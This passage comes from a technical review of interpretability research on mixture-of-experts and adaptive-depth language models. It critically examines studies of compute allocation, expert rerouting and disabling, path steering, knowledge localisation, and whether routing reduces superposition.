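Cowsik and colleagues also looked for a pattern in which inputs make tokens return to modules they have already visited. This time they used a better test than inspecting examples, checking whether two separately trained networks reuse modules on the same inputs. If they do, the cause must be in the inputs rather than an accident of one network's training.

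For images, parameter reuse does follow something a person can name. High-reuse images are complex scenes without a single object to pick out. Low-reuse images were harder to describe, and Cowsik and colleagues guess that an object fills most of the picture. Images with high reuse in the top-1 network tend to have high reuse in the top-2 network too, although the top-2 network reuses less on average (about 15% of its parameters). Reuse in the top-2 network wasn't correlated with skipping, so the network seems to use different features for reuse and skipping.

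For text, Cowsik and colleagues compared two top-2 networks, one with skipping and one without. Module reuse in the two networks was not correlated across documents, and it didn't match any notable feature of the text. They conclude that reuse in language is "most likely random".

That conclusion may be too strong. In the language network that skips, reuse is strongly correlated with compute because a token with more visits has more chances to return to a module. The other language network has no skipping, so it lacks this source of variation, which could hide a weaker pattern that the two share. A fairer comparison would use two networks with the same skipping target that differ only in their initial weights.

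Even so, the result is a useful warning that the architecture doesn't guarantee that a quantity produced by learned routing will follow a property of the input. Cowsik and colleagues also don't report the two-network test for skipping, so it's unclear whether another DNA would allocate its compute to the same images or documents.

### A trained router and an oracle

An allocation that is easy to describe can still be a poor guide to what a token needs. In *Duo-LLM*, Alizadeh, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) studied this by building a 12-layer language model with two MLPs in every layer, one 16 times smaller than the other. During the main training run, each token went to the big or the small MLP at random at each layer, so the model learned to work with any of the 2¹² = 4,096 possible combinations per token.

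They then compared two ways of choosing MLPs. A trained router picks the MLP from the token's hidden state, with a loss term that keeps its use of big MLPs within a budget. An oracle tries every combination that fits the budget and keeps the one that gives the true next token the highest probability.

The router did much worse than the oracle. Its perplexity was closer to that of the best fixed pattern, which uses the big MLPs in the same layers for every token. So most of what the router achieved may have come from choosing good layers for the big MLPs rather than from treating tokens differently.

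The oracle and the router also distributed the big MLPs differently across layers. With four big MLPs per token, the oracle favoured late layers. With six it used all layers about equally, and with eight it favoured early ones. The router favoured late layers at all three budgets. The router also gave more compute to tokens near the start of a sequence. Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that later tokens need less because they have more context, which is plausible and easy to understand. But when they reduced the oracle's budget from six big MLPs to two over the course of a sequence, perplexity was worse than with four throughout.

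#### What the oracle knows

The oracle is an imperfect measure of how much compute a token needs, because it chooses the route using the correct next token. With a single big MLP per token, it achieved lower perplexity than the model did with big MLPs in all 12 layers. It did best with six, which Alizadeh and colleagues suggest may be because that budget allows the most combinations (924).

Selection alone could produce this effect. If the combinations differed only by normally distributed noise, the best of 12 would be about 1.6 standard deviations better than average, and the best of 924 about 3.2. A real router couldn't achieve this gain, because it would have to predict the noise. The same applies to the test with a shrinking budget. The oracle can choose from 495 combinations with four big MLPs but only 66 with two, so a constant budget may look better partly because it offers more choice.

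#### Surprise and benefit

A more reliable result is that more compute reduces the loss on some hard tokens but not others. This comes from comparing a token's loss with small MLPs throughout, with big MLPs throughout and with the oracle's choice. Many words can follow "This can be a", and the loss on "relationship" stayed high in all three cases. The loss on "research" after "This is not a" was also high with small MLPs, but more compute reduced it, probably because the wider context pointed to that word.

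Program code shows the same distinction. With small MLPs, the tokens at the start of each line had high losses, because a programmer's next step is hard to predict. The tokens that gained most from the oracle included "filter", "len" and "None", several of which come later in their lines. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that high loss is a poor sign that a token needs more compute, and that the potential reduction in loss would be a better one.

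This complicates the preliminary finding of Raposo and colleagues. If their routers allocate more compute to tokens with uncertain predictions, "uncertainty" may describe the allocation accurately, but some of those tokens will remain uncertain however much compute they get.

### Whether depth follows difficulty

Difficulty can also mean how hard a person finds a whole problem, which can differ from the difficulty of predicting single tokens. *Multiple Token Divergence* (2025) reports that, across step-by-step solutions to problems graded by difficulty, the language model MiMo-7B had a slightly lower average loss per token on harder problems (a correlation of −0.25). Its total loss was higher because solutions to harder problems are longer. A router that followed token loss perfectly could therefore allocate less compute per token to the problems people find harder.

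*Post-Trained MoE Can Skip Half Experts via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that compute followed the characteristics of tokens within a response rather than the overall difficulty of the task. The method gives a trained MoE model extra experts that do nothing, then trains the new model to imitate the original. On responses to 110 prompts from 11 benchmarks, the new model used more working experts for tokens where it was uncertain or where its predictions differed more from the original's.

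#### Which words get more passes

*Mixture-of-Recursions* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct claim about meaning. Its model applies the same stack of layers up to three times, and before each pass a router selects the tokens that continue. By design, all tokens go through the first pass, two thirds go through the second, and one third go through the last.

Adaptive depth improved performance with one type of router but not with another. In models with at most two passes and 20 billion training tokens, the loss was 2.775 with adaptive depth and 2.808 when every token got both passes, and the adaptive model used 25% less training compute. With a router that fixed each token's depth at the start, a model with up to three passes had a loss of 2.916, worse than the 2.847 of a model that gave every token three.

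Bae and colleagues say that the number of passes a token gets closely follows its "semantic importance". Their evidence is one short passage, which fits the claim poorly. Content-rich tokens such as "Drugs" get three passes, but function words and punctuation get two, and words of moderate importance usually get one. If the number of passes followed importance, words of moderate importance would get more passes than function words and punctuation. "People" also gets three passes, but it is the first token of the passage, so its position might be the reason.

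*Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026) reports averages, rather than an example, for models that also repeat their layers but have no learned rule for stopping.

| Type of token | Average depth on FineWeb-Edu | Order on TinyStories |
|---|---|---|
| Space | 3.58 | shallowest |
| Numeral | 3.81 | deepest |
| Punctuation | 4.16 | second shallowest |
| Word | 4.25 | second deepest |

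Spaces stop earliest in both models, but numerals go deepest in the model trained on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, and are second shallowest in the one trained on educational web pages. The paper's explanation is that TinyStories has simple, recurring arithmetic that extra passes help with, while numerals on web pages are often isolated and can't be worked out. That would fit the idea that tokens get more passes when more passes could help. However, the models also differed in scale, and the explanation came after the result. It would be more convincing if it correctly predicted the depth of numerals in a third dataset, such as arithmetic exercises.

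#### Routing whole questions

Other methods choose layers for a whole input instead of for each token. *Skip a Layer or Loop it?* (2025) searched for the best sequence of layers for individual questions and often found one that was shorter or more accurate than the model's normal order. Like the oracle, the search needed the correct answers.

In *Dr.LLM*, Heakl, Gubri and colleagues (2025) used such a search to produce 4,000 training examples, then trained small routers to decide whether to skip each layer, run it once or run it twice for a given input. They left the language model itself unchanged. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on DART, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 35.2% to 38.6%, while layer applications per question fell from 422 to 413.

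The routers often repeated late layers on mathematics problems from DART, and did so less on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Heakl and colleagues take this as a sign that deeper reasoning needs more late computation. But the two datasets differ in subject and answer format as well as difficulty, so comparing the five difficulty levels within DART is more relevant. Heakl and colleagues plot layer use by level but report no correlation between the two.

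Heakl and colleagues also tested whether the routers just recognise the type of question. Routers that received only the input embeddings reached 30.0% on DART, worse than the model without routing. They conclude that the normal routers respond to the model's internal state rather than the question type. The result shows that good routing needs more than the embeddings. But a model's later hidden states probably represent the question type more clearly than its embeddings do, so the normal routers could still rely on question type. Training routers with only a label for the dataset and difficulty level as input would test this more directly.

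Even without a router, how much of its depth a transformer uses may follow the difficulty of the problem. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) studied ordinary transformers on a relational reasoning task. In the models with the clearest effect, plausible predictions appeared in earlier layers on easier problems, although every token passed through all the layers.

### Simple predictors to beat

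An explanation of compute allocation based on objects, meaning or difficulty should predict the allocation better than easily measured properties do. The table lists some rival explanations and cases where their predictions would differ from those of the proposed one.

| Proposed explanation | Simpler predictor | Case where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries of objects | Edge density of the patch | Gravel or leaves, far from any outline |
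| Uninformative text | Share of symbols and word pieces | A repetitive legal notice in plain English |
| Importance of a word | How common the word is | The same word in a central and a minor role |
| Difficulty of a prediction | Position in the sequence | The same sentence early and late in a long document |

*Dynamic Parameterization Is Not Dynamic Inference* (2026) warns that a fixed dependence on position can easily be mistaken for variation between tokens. It recommends comparing a model with a static baseline that matches its compute use at each combination of layer and position, not just its average for each layer. For the router of Alizadeh and colleagues, such a baseline would use the big MLPs more often in late layers and at the start of a sequence, whatever the tokens were.

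The mix of tokens can also mislead. *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade As Depth Specialization* (2026) found that two collections of text can appear to depend differently on a model's depth because they contain different mixes of token types. It recommends measuring the effect separately for each type. For the language DNA's low-compute documents, this would mean comparing punctuation with punctuation and ordinary words with ordinary words. If the difference in compute disappeared, the documents would get less compute because they contain more of the token types that get little, and there would be no need to call them noisy.

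One could fit a model that predicts each token's compute in a DNA from all of these simple properties, then add the proposed explanation, such as hand-drawn object outlines or human ratings of a word's importance. The explanation is useful to the extent that it improves predictions on new images or documents. This doesn't require training another DNA, because the existing ones already provide the compute per token.

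## Does changing a token's route change what the model does?

A route can have a clear name, such as "speech verbs", without its experts doing anything special for those tokens. The router computes its scores from a hidden state that contains information about the token's language, grammar and meaning, so routes will correlate with those properties whatever the experts do. Ye and colleagues argue that paths are monosemantic, but they also call such correlations "unsurprising".

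Changing a token's route is a better test. For example, "said" often precedes a quotation mark. If the usual path for "said" helps the model predict the quotation mark, sending "said" to other experts should make the model less likely to predict one. It should also harm predictions right after "said" more than predictions after other words. A general drop in quality would be weaker evidence, because almost any disturbance to a network causes one.

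### Selected experts that do very little

A selected expert may add almost nothing to the residual stream. Its contribution is pᵢEᵢ(x), which depends on the size of its output as well as its router weight. Suppose a token goes to two experts and the hidden state has two dimensions:

| Expert | Router weight | Expert's output | Added to the hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | (0.1, 0.1) | (0.08, 0.08) |
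| B | 0.2 | (3, −1) | (0.6, −0.2) |

A path that lists only the top experts would include A and omit B, although B changes the hidden state more than five times as much. *Autonomy-of-Experts Models* (2025) calls this separation between the router's decision and the expert's computation a challenge inherent in traditional MoE models.

In OLMoE, router weight is a poor predictor of which selected expert is most useful. *Beyond Routing* (2026) kept each token's eight experts and their total weight fixed, and compared the effect of putting all the weight on a single expert. The expert with the highest router weight was the best choice 17.2% of the time, not much above the 12.5% expected by chance. The rank correlation between weight and usefulness was 0.03. An expert that does badly alone may still improve a mixture, so these results don't show that the weights are useless, but they are a reason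 not to assume that the top-weighted expert matters most.

*MoE Lens* (2026) reports contrary evidence from DeepSeekMoE, where the top-weighted expert plus the residual stream closely approximated the output of the whole layer. But the full output also includes the residual stream, so the two could look similar even if the expert contributed little.

The best reason to expect a link between an expert's selection and its contribution is the way the router and experts are trained together. Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026) point out in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* that when a token with hidden state x goes to an expert, training changes both the expert's row of the router matrix and the expert's input weights along the direction of x. Both are therefore shaped by the same tokens, and a token with a high router score should also activate the expert strongly. They found this pattern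 in OLMoE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B. However, they measured activity at the expert's input neurons, and a strong response there can still produce an output that has no effect on later layers.

### What the available tests can establish

| Test | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Disable an expert | The model depended on the expert for this output | Other experts may compensate and hide the dependence |
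| Force a different route | The chosen experts can push the output in some direction | The experts receive unfamiliar inputs |
| Change the hidden state that the router reads | Some feature of the hidden state affects the route | The same change may reach the experts and later layers |
| Measure an expert's direct contribution | How much the expert adds, and which words it favours | Later layers may ignore or cancel it |

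Disabling an expert can also change how much the other experts contribute. If we block expert A in the example, the router picks a third expert in its place, and B now has the highest score. In a model that rescales the weights to add up to one, B's weight rises from 0.2 to at least 0.5. The output could change a lot even though A contributed very little. Setting A's output to zero without replacing it avoids this problem, but the layer then uses one fewer expert than usual.

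Forcing a different route has a more serious problem: an expert learns only from the tokens it receives, so it may produce nonsense for a token that the router would never have sent it. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) reports that, in a model that uses eight experts per token, keeping the router's choices but discarding its weights raised perplexity by 50%, while choosing eight experts at random raised it by 1,667%. The choice of experts clearly matters, but some of the larger increase may come from giving experts unfamiliar inputs rather than from losing what the usual experts do. Gu and colleagues avoided this problem by restricting the paths during training, but this also gave the experts time to adapt.

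We can steer the router's input in two ways. If we add a vector δ only to the copy of the hidden state that the router reads, the scores become W(x + δ) = Wx + Wδ. This adds a fixed number to each expert's score, so it is another way of forcing a route. If we add δ to the hidden state itself, the experts also receive the change, and it stays in the residual stream. We then can't tell whether a change in the output came from the new route or directly from δ.

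### Experts that write in one direction

Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, made these tests easier by building a model with very simple experts. Each of its eight layers has 1,024 of them, and an expert computes

E(x) = s(a · x) b

where a and b are learned vectors and s is a simple nonlinear function. The expert measures how far the hidden state points along a, then adds a multiple of b. Since b is the same for every token, multiplying it by the matrix that turns hidden states into word scores shows which words the expert promotes. One expert promotes "before", "after" and "prior", and another promotes "London", "Paris" and "Berlin".

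The router, which is also unusual, projects each token's hidden state into a 64-dimensional space where every expert has a learned position called a centroid. It picks the experts whose centroids have the highest cosine similarity to the projected state. Each token passes through 12 experts per layer, either all at once or in three rounds of four.

Ternovtsii and Bilak inspected the 8,192 experts and judged only about 15% to be clear specialists and 65% to be moderately polysemantic. These results don't support their description of the experts as "monosemantic by construction". An expert that writes in a single direction can still promote unrelated words.

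#### What the interventions did

In one experiment, tokens were steered by adding an expert's centroid to the token's position. If both vectors have length one, this halves the angle between the token and the centroid. Steering towards an expert for words about time raised the probability of such words by a median of 321% over 44 prompts, including unrelated ones such as "The recipe calls for". For an expert in place names, the median increase was 56%. Effects in six other categories ranged from 3% for social words to 71% for emotional ones.

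These effects don't come from the target expert alone, because moving a token changes its similarity to all 1,024 experts in the layer. In one test, Ternovtsii and Bilak raised the probability of time words by 567% by steering towards the time expert. When they also steered towards a geographic expert in the same layer, the increase was only 41%, but it was still 513% when the second expert was in another layer. They don't report a comparison with steering towards random centroids.

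They did use random experts as a control when they blocked single experts:

| Words the expert promotes | Change in their probability, expert blocked | Change, random expert blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Time | −33.7% | 0.0% |
| Places | −23.2% | 0.0% |
| Numbers | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Connectives such as "Moreover" | −0.4% | 0.0% |

Blocking a random expert is a weak control. A token uses only 12 of the 1,024 experts in a layer, so the blocked expert is usually one it wouldn't have visited anyway, and blocking it changes nothing. A fairer comparison would block another expert that the token does use. In one late layer, switching off whichever expert had the highest weight changed the distribution over next words by an average of 0.162 (measured by KL divergence, which is zero when nothing changes). Blocking the time expert changed it by 0.139. The time expert's overall effect therefore wasn't unusual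 for a heavily used expert, so the evidence for its label has to come from which words changed.

The number and connective experts had almost no effect because the router rarely selected them for the test prompts. A researcher could read their output vectors correctly and still wrongly conclude that the model relies on them for those prompts.

Rewriting the geographic expert's output vector gave the clearest result. The probability of place names fell by 46% on relevant prompts and didn't change on control prompts. This is good evidence that the expert helps to produce place names, although the lack of change on control prompts is less informative if the router doesn't send their tokens to that expert.

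Steering also worked in a version with an ordinary linear router, so such control doesn't require the special router. The largest effect in that version was a 293% increase for place names. The advantage of centroids is that a researcher can find experts by their positions, without running prompts through the model.

Ternovtsii and Bilak found in a companion paper, *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), that five different routing designs reached nearly the same perplexity. The experts still contributed to the predictions, since setting all their outputs to zero raised perplexity from 33.9 to 494.5. Many ways of dividing work among experts may therefore perform about equally well, even if particular experts matter once a model is trained. But the models in both papers have at most 84 million parameters and were trained on a collection of Wikipedia articles. The experts in large models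 are full MLPs, which can write in many directions.

### Forcing a whole path

Those tests mostly changed one expert at a time. In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) tested whole paths in Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model in which Ye and colleagues had followed the colon's path. For each use of the colon or each concept, they collected example tokens and found the most common top expert in every layer. While the model generated text, they added a fixed number to the score of each layer's top expert across a band of layers. They didn't edit the experts' inputs directly, so at the first steered layer only the choice and weighting of experts changed.

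Forcing a colon from a Python type declaration onto the path that colons take in clock times raised the share of digits in the model's output from 9% to 79%. A path of random experts lowered it to 2%. Athmaram and colleagues describe the result as a 44-fold increase over the random path, but the increase over the unsteered model was about ninefold.

The example outputs include "188108824081", which is not a time. The path seems to promote digits rather than clock times, so its name is only partly right. Steering only the first generated token raised the share of digits to 21%, and steering the first four raised it to 60%, so much of the effect came from the model continuing the digits it had already written.

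Paths for concepts had much less effect on the text. Athmaram and colleagues built a path from Chinese words about religion and forced 60 neutral English prompts onto it. English religious words became seven times as likely as with a random path. The model can't simply have been repeating the tokens used to build the path, so the result supports the claim that some paths carry meaning across languages. But the total probability of those words was still below 1%, and the generated text hardly changed. Of nine concepts, only religion and money had strong effects. Six, including medicine and food, had no reliable effect.

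#### The path or the weight

A path doesn't record how much weight each expert receives, and the weights had a large effect in these experiments. When Athmaram and colleagues added 6 to the scores, the target was already the top expert in every steered layer. Adding 8 left the path of top experts unchanged but raised the probability of clock-time tokens from 14% to 46%. At that setting, the target expert had about 96% of the weight, compared with about 42% for a typical top expert. The other seven experts shared the remaining 4%, so forcing the path also nearly switched them off.

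They checked whether any expert given that much weight would have the same effect. Experts picked at random didn't raise the probability of religious words. Those words were 3.7 times as likely with the religion experts as with experts the model used about equally often, and 6.6 times as likely as with experts that had similarly large outputs. On a second list of religious words, however, the advantage over experts with similarly large outputs was only 1.5-fold. With a more typical weight, the religion experts still made words on the first list 3.5 times as likely as in the unsteered model, though the uncertainty was large (1.4 to 9.8 times). The increase on the second list wasn't statistically significant. Which experts are chosen probably matters, but the main reported effects depend on giving them unusually large weights.

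A test in OLMoE shows how far such an intervention can push a model from its normal behaviour. The unmodified model's average loss per token was 8.6 on the digit-filled continuations, compared with 0.8 on its own text. Keeping the total expert weight at its usual level reduced the loss to 5.9, which is still very high.

Athmaram and colleagues also tested experts that the model had selected itself. They removed one target expert in one layer and compared the effect with that of removing a matched expert. They found no reliable difference for religion or clock times. The model may have compensated for the missing expert, and it already gave the correct clock-time tokens a probability of 99.98%, so an effect would have been hard to detect. They have shown that a forced path can influence the output, but not that the model depends on that path when it processes such tokens normally.

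### Disabling the experts behind a fact

Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, came closer to testing what a model needs. They used questions that a model may answer correctly in some languages and wrongly in others. For example, when asked which species is usually associated with the first stone tools, it may correctly name *Homo habilis* in English but not in Romanian. Experts that are more active when the answer is right may be involved in recalling the fact.

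They asked GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-30B-A3B factual questions in 12 to 42 languages and picked experts for each question as follows:

1. They averaged each expert's weight over all the tokens in the question and answer, and subtracted its average for that language.
2. They excluded the first and last few layers, as well as experts that ranked among the most heavily weighted for many different questions.
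3. They kept experts whose weights were significantly higher in the languages with correct answers, by more than a minimum amount.
4. If more than 25 experts remained, they kept the 25 with the strongest differences.

This left an average of about 20 experts per question in GLM and 17 in Qwen, out of roughly 6,000. They disabled these experts together and asked the question again in every language. The table shows the share of originally correct answers that became wrong.

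| Disabled experts | GLM-4.5-Air | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Those picked for the question | 48.0% | 35.5% |
| Those picked for another question | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| Random set of the same size | 5.0% | 4.4% |

The second row is the most useful control. Experts picked for other facts did little more damage than random ones, so the method isn't just finding experts the model needs for every factual question. GLM could no longer answer 18% of the questions correctly in any language.

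It is less certain that the experts retrieve the fact. Bandarkar and colleagues included the answer's tokens when they averaged the weights. A correct answer contains the words "Homo habilis" or their translation and a wrong one usually doesn't, so the method may also pick experts that process those words once the model has begun to write them. Repeating the selection with only the question's tokens would reduce this problem. Another useful control would be to disable experts whose weights on the same question were equally high but didn't differ between correct and wrong answers.

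Boosting the experts' scores instead of disabling them didn't help the model answer. Bandarkar and colleagues conclude that the experts are necessary but not sufficient, probably because they depend on information from earlier layers. But about half of GLM's correct answers, and nearly two thirds of Qwen's, survived when the experts were disabled, so "necessary" is too strong for those answers. The model may have reached some of them by another route. Disabling experts also turned 3% to 4% of wrong answers into correct ones. It did much less damage to answers about facts that the model got right in over 80% of the languages.

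The method averages over all the tokens in a sequence, so these sets of experts aren't paths either. One expert in a set may have processed the word "stone" and another the word "species". A fact could depend on about 20 experts even if no single token was routed to more than a few of them.

### What remains untested

Ye and colleagues showed that only the router-visible part of a hidden state determines which experts a token goes to. They suggest that changing this part could steer the selection "without corrupting content", but leave open whether routing and content are also separate in the model's behaviour. Athmaram and colleagues didn't test this because they changed the router's scores, not the hidden state.

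In OLMoE, Ahrac and colleagues kept the selected experts and their weights fixed but removed the component along the router's direction from the experts' inputs, one layer at a time. In 15 of 16 layers, this raised the loss 1.6 to 54 times as much as removing other directions that the experts read typically did. The experts evidently use the same information that the router reads, so changing it would probably affect what the experts compute as well as which of them run.

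One could measure the two effects separately by giving the changed hidden state only to the router in one run and only to the experts in another. If changing only the router's input reproduced most of the change in behaviour, steering through the router-visible part of the hidden state would work roughly as Ye and colleagues hope.

There is no causal test of paths in DNAs. Cowsik and colleagues didn't report changing a path and measuring the output. Their closest experiment was image reconstruction, which kept the routes fixed and changed the pixels. It shows what kind of image leads to a set of routes, but not how those routes affect the classification.

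A first test could use tokens whose two highest router probabilities are almost equal. Sending such a token to the second-ranked module would be a small intervention, and that module would probably have processed similar tokens in training. The path taken by full stops may carry out sentence-level attention, so one could reroute a nearly tied full stop and check whether predictions in the next sentence get worse. Rerouting a nearly tied comma would provide a comparison, since moving any token also changes which tokens can attend to each other.

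## Are models with learned routing easier to interpret than dense ones?

The main reason to expect models with learned routing to be easier to interpret than dense ones is that routing might reduce superposition, which makes the neurons of dense networks hard to interpret. (A neuron is one entry in the intermediate vector of an MLP or an expert.)

### More features than dimensions

A network uses superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is any property of the input that the network keeps track of, such as "this word is a surname". With two dimensions, a network can give two features directions at right angles and read each of them without error. It can also fit in a third feature by spacing the directions 120° apart:

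feature 1 = (1, 0), feature 2 = (−0.5, 0.87), feature 3 = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read feature 1, the network multiplies the hidden state by (1, 0). If only feature 2 is present, the result is −0.5, and ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, turns this into the correct answer, 0. If features 1 and 2 are both present, the hidden state is (0.5, 0.87) and the reading for feature 1 is 0.5 instead of 1. So errors arise only when features occur together. If each feature is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, a given pair occurs together in only 0.01% of them, so the extra feature adds very little error. But a neuron that reads one feature's direction also responds to the other features, which makes it polysemantic.

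Routing could help because features that go to different experts can't interfere with each other inside those experts. But dividing the features is not enough by itself. Suppose a dense layer holds 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, and an MoE layer splits them evenly among ten experts with 10 dimensions each. A feature now shares its expert with 99 others instead of 999, but directions are harder to keep apart in 10 dimensions. The average squared overlap between two random directions in m dimensions is 1/m, so the average total for one feature is 999/100 in the dense layer and 99/10 in the expert, or about 10 in both cases.

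Superposition falls only if the experts hold fewer features or have more dimensions in total. Real MoE models have more dimensions than dense models that use the same compute per token, so it matters a great deal whether a comparison matches models by total or active parameters.

### A toy model with equal parameters

In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) trained small dense and MoE networks with the same total number of hidden dimensions to compress 100 numbers, each representing a feature, and then recover them. The dense network had 20 hidden dimensions, and the MoE models divided 20 among 4, 10 or 20 experts. Each expert computes ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where the weight matrix W compresses the input x and its transpose expands it again.

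The dense network represented the most features per dimension. The MoE models stayed closer to one, and their ratio fell as the number of experts rose. But the dense network recovered the input more accurately at every level of feature sparsity, because superposition let it represent more features. This accuracy gap narrowed with more experts. The abstract's suggestion that MoE models may become more interpretable "without sacrificing performance" therefore goes beyond what this experiment shows.

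Chaudhari and colleagues attribute the reduction to network sparsity, the share of experts that process an input. But that share was nearly constant in the three MoE models (1 of 4, 2 of 10 and 5 of 20), so the trend follows the number of experts. They varied sparsity in another experiment, with one active expert out of one, two or three, but the total number of parameters also grew.

Their measure may also exaggerate the trend. It averages the features per dimension over the experts, weighted by each expert's average routing weight, then divides by the number of experts used per input. Renormalised routing weights already add up to one, so the division would shrink the measure in models that use more experts per input. That number rose from one to five across the three MoE models. This doesn't affect the comparison between the dense network and the four-expert model, which uses one expert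 per input.

In this work, "more monosemantic" means only "less superposition". A neuron can respond to several features without superposition if the features' directions are at right angles to each other but don't line up with the neurons. Superposition also remained common. In 100 toy models with ten experts each, 46% of experts had no features free of superposition, and the models averaged only about seven such features out of 100.

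### Can one neuron identify a concept?

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst and colleagues tested whether the advantage exists in real language models. They used k-sparse probing, which measures how many neurons it takes to recognise a concept. (The k counts neurons here, not experts.) For a concept such as "this token is in the denominator of a LaTeX fraction", the method works as follows:

1. Collect tokens that fit the concept and tokens that don't.
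2. For each neuron, compute the difference between its average activation on the two groups.
3. Keep the k neurons with the largest differences, and train a simple classifier on those neurons alone.
4. Test the classifier on tokens that it has not seen.

Suppose neuron A averages 2.0 on denominators and 0.1 on other tokens, while neuron B averages 0.9 and 0.4. With k = 1, the classifier uses only A. If A also responds strongly to dates, the classifier will wrongly flag dates as denominators, and it will need B and other neurons to tell them apart. The classifier is scored by F1, which combines the share of flagged tokens that are denominators with the share of denominators that are flagged. If it flags 150 tokens, including 90 of the 100 denominators, these shares are 60% and 90%, and F1 is 0.72.

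A high score at k = 1 shows that one neuron is enough to recognise the concept, but not that the neuron responds only to that concept. A neuron that responds to both denominators and Norwegian place names could still score highly for denominators if the test contained no Norwegian place names.

Herbst and colleagues probed six dense and six MoE models for 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 12 LaTeX concepts, 20 concepts in program code and 10 properties of the text itself, such as whether a token contains a digit. Each probe used between 1 and 64 neurons, and where possible they compared models with similar numbers of active parameters. MoE models had an advantage in all four categories. It was largest when probes used a single neuron (k = 1), where the MoE experts often reached nearly perfect scores.

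OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters per token, also did better than the dense OLMo-7B, which uses all 7 billion. Models that activate a smaller share of their experts tended to score higher. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6% of its experts per token, did better than Mixtral, which uses 25%. Herbst and colleagues conclude that sparse routing, rather than the number of parameters, is the main cause of these differences.

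#### Two advantages for the experts

The probes' task differed between the two kinds of model, because a dense MLP was tested on all the tokens and an expert only on those its router had sent it. Any linear router tends to keep similar tokens together, as the geometric account predicts, so an expert's probe works on a sample the router has already sorted.

This could raise the scores considerably. The original samples contain equal numbers of tokens that fit the concept and tokens that don't, so a classifier that always answers "yes" has an F1 of 0.67. If the router sends an expert 300 denominators and 20 other tokens, the same classifier has an F1 of 0.97. The filter also leaves some misses out of the score. If an expert receives 5% of all denominators and one of its neurons identifies all of those, the neuron still misses the other 95% in the full text.

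The MoE models also had more chances of a high score, because Herbst and colleagues reported the best result for each concept from any layer and, in MoE models, any expert. The table shows how many components were compared and how many of the 5,000 tokens each receives on average if routing is even.

| Model | Share of experts used per token | Components to choose from | Tokens per component |
|---|---|---|---|
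| OLMo-7B (dense) | none | 32 | 5,000 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25% | 256 | 1,250 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 12.5% | 768 | 625 |
| OLMoE | 12.5% | 1,024 | 625 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.25% | 6,144 | about 310 |

A quarter of the tokens served as the test set, which leaves about 78 per expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B. If every probe were really 80% accurate and made independent errors, the best of 32 probes tested on 1,250 tokens each would score about 82% by luck, while the best of 6,144 tested on 78 tokens each would score about 95%. Using a separate set of tokens to choose the best probe would prevent this inflation, but Herbst and colleagues don't describe one.

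They acknowledge that the router has already acted as a coarse filter, but they report no control in the probing experiments for this or for the number of candidates. Comparing OLMoE with OLMo-7B controls for total parameters, but OLMoE still has both advantages. The same objection applies to the trend with sparsity, because the sparsest model has the narrowest filter and the most candidates. Mixtral's experts may have started as copies of one MLP, which could also explain its low scores.

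MoE neurons may still have an advantage, but we can't tell from these results how large it is. A fairer test would score every MoE neuron on all the tokens and count its activation as zero when the router doesn't select its expert. Another would test dense neurons on a subset of tokens too, by dividing each MLP's neurons into 64 groups and scoring each group only on the tokens that a random router assigns to it.

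### Labels for whole experts

Ye and colleagues looked for single meanings in paths, while Herbst and colleagues looked for them in whole experts. Herbst's group reasoned that an expert with fairly clean neurons and a coherent set of inputs should have a task that a person can describe.

They measured how strongly an expert acted on a token by the length of what it added to the residual stream, not by its router weight alone. For each expert, they took the 40 text snippets, out of about 62,500, on which it had the strongest effect. A language model read 20 of these, along with the words the expert promoted, and wrote a one-sentence label. A second language model used the label to pick out 10 of the expert's remaining snippets from a set that also held 10 snippets from other experts in the same layer.

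They did this for every expert in eight layers of OLMoE and three layers each of ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Most labels had an F1 above 0.8, and those for Qwen3-30B-A3B often exceeded 0.9. When the method failed, the label was often too narrow. One expert promoted ordinary verbs after words such as "to" and "can", but its label covered only verbs of achievement. The second model therefore rejected "pull" and "call", and the label scored 0.18.

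The labels describe each expert's most extreme behaviour, because all 40 snippets come from the top 0.1%. Lasy and colleagues looked at what predicted an expert's selection more generally and found a mixture of subjects. Both findings could be true of the same expert. A better test of the label would draw snippets from the expert's whole range. Herbst and colleagues also didn't label groups of neurons in a dense model, so we can't tell from the scores whether experts are easier to describe than parts of a dense network of the same size.

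#### Checking the labels against the output

They also tested whether experts promote the words that their labels suggest. A language model used the labels to write sentences with a trigger word and a target word. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the target is "room" and the trigger is the "the" before it. The researchers multiplied each expert's contribution at the trigger by the vector that converts hidden states into a score for the target, then ranked all the experts in the layer by the result. They tested ten experts from each of three OLMoE layers, with 20 sentences per expert.

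In most cases, the labelled expert ranked first or among the top eight. But OLMoE uses only eight experts per token, so a selected expert that promotes the target at all will usually rank in the top eight, and only ranking first is strong evidence. On sentences written for other experts, the router left the labelled expert out 80% of the time, which is also unremarkable because uniform routing would leave it out 87.5% of the time.

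The router selected the experts much more consistently on sentences that matched the experts' labels than on sentences that didn't. This is evidence that the labels predict when an expert runs. Herbst and colleagues call the method causal attribution, but it measures only an expert's direct contribution to the output.

#### Narrow tasks

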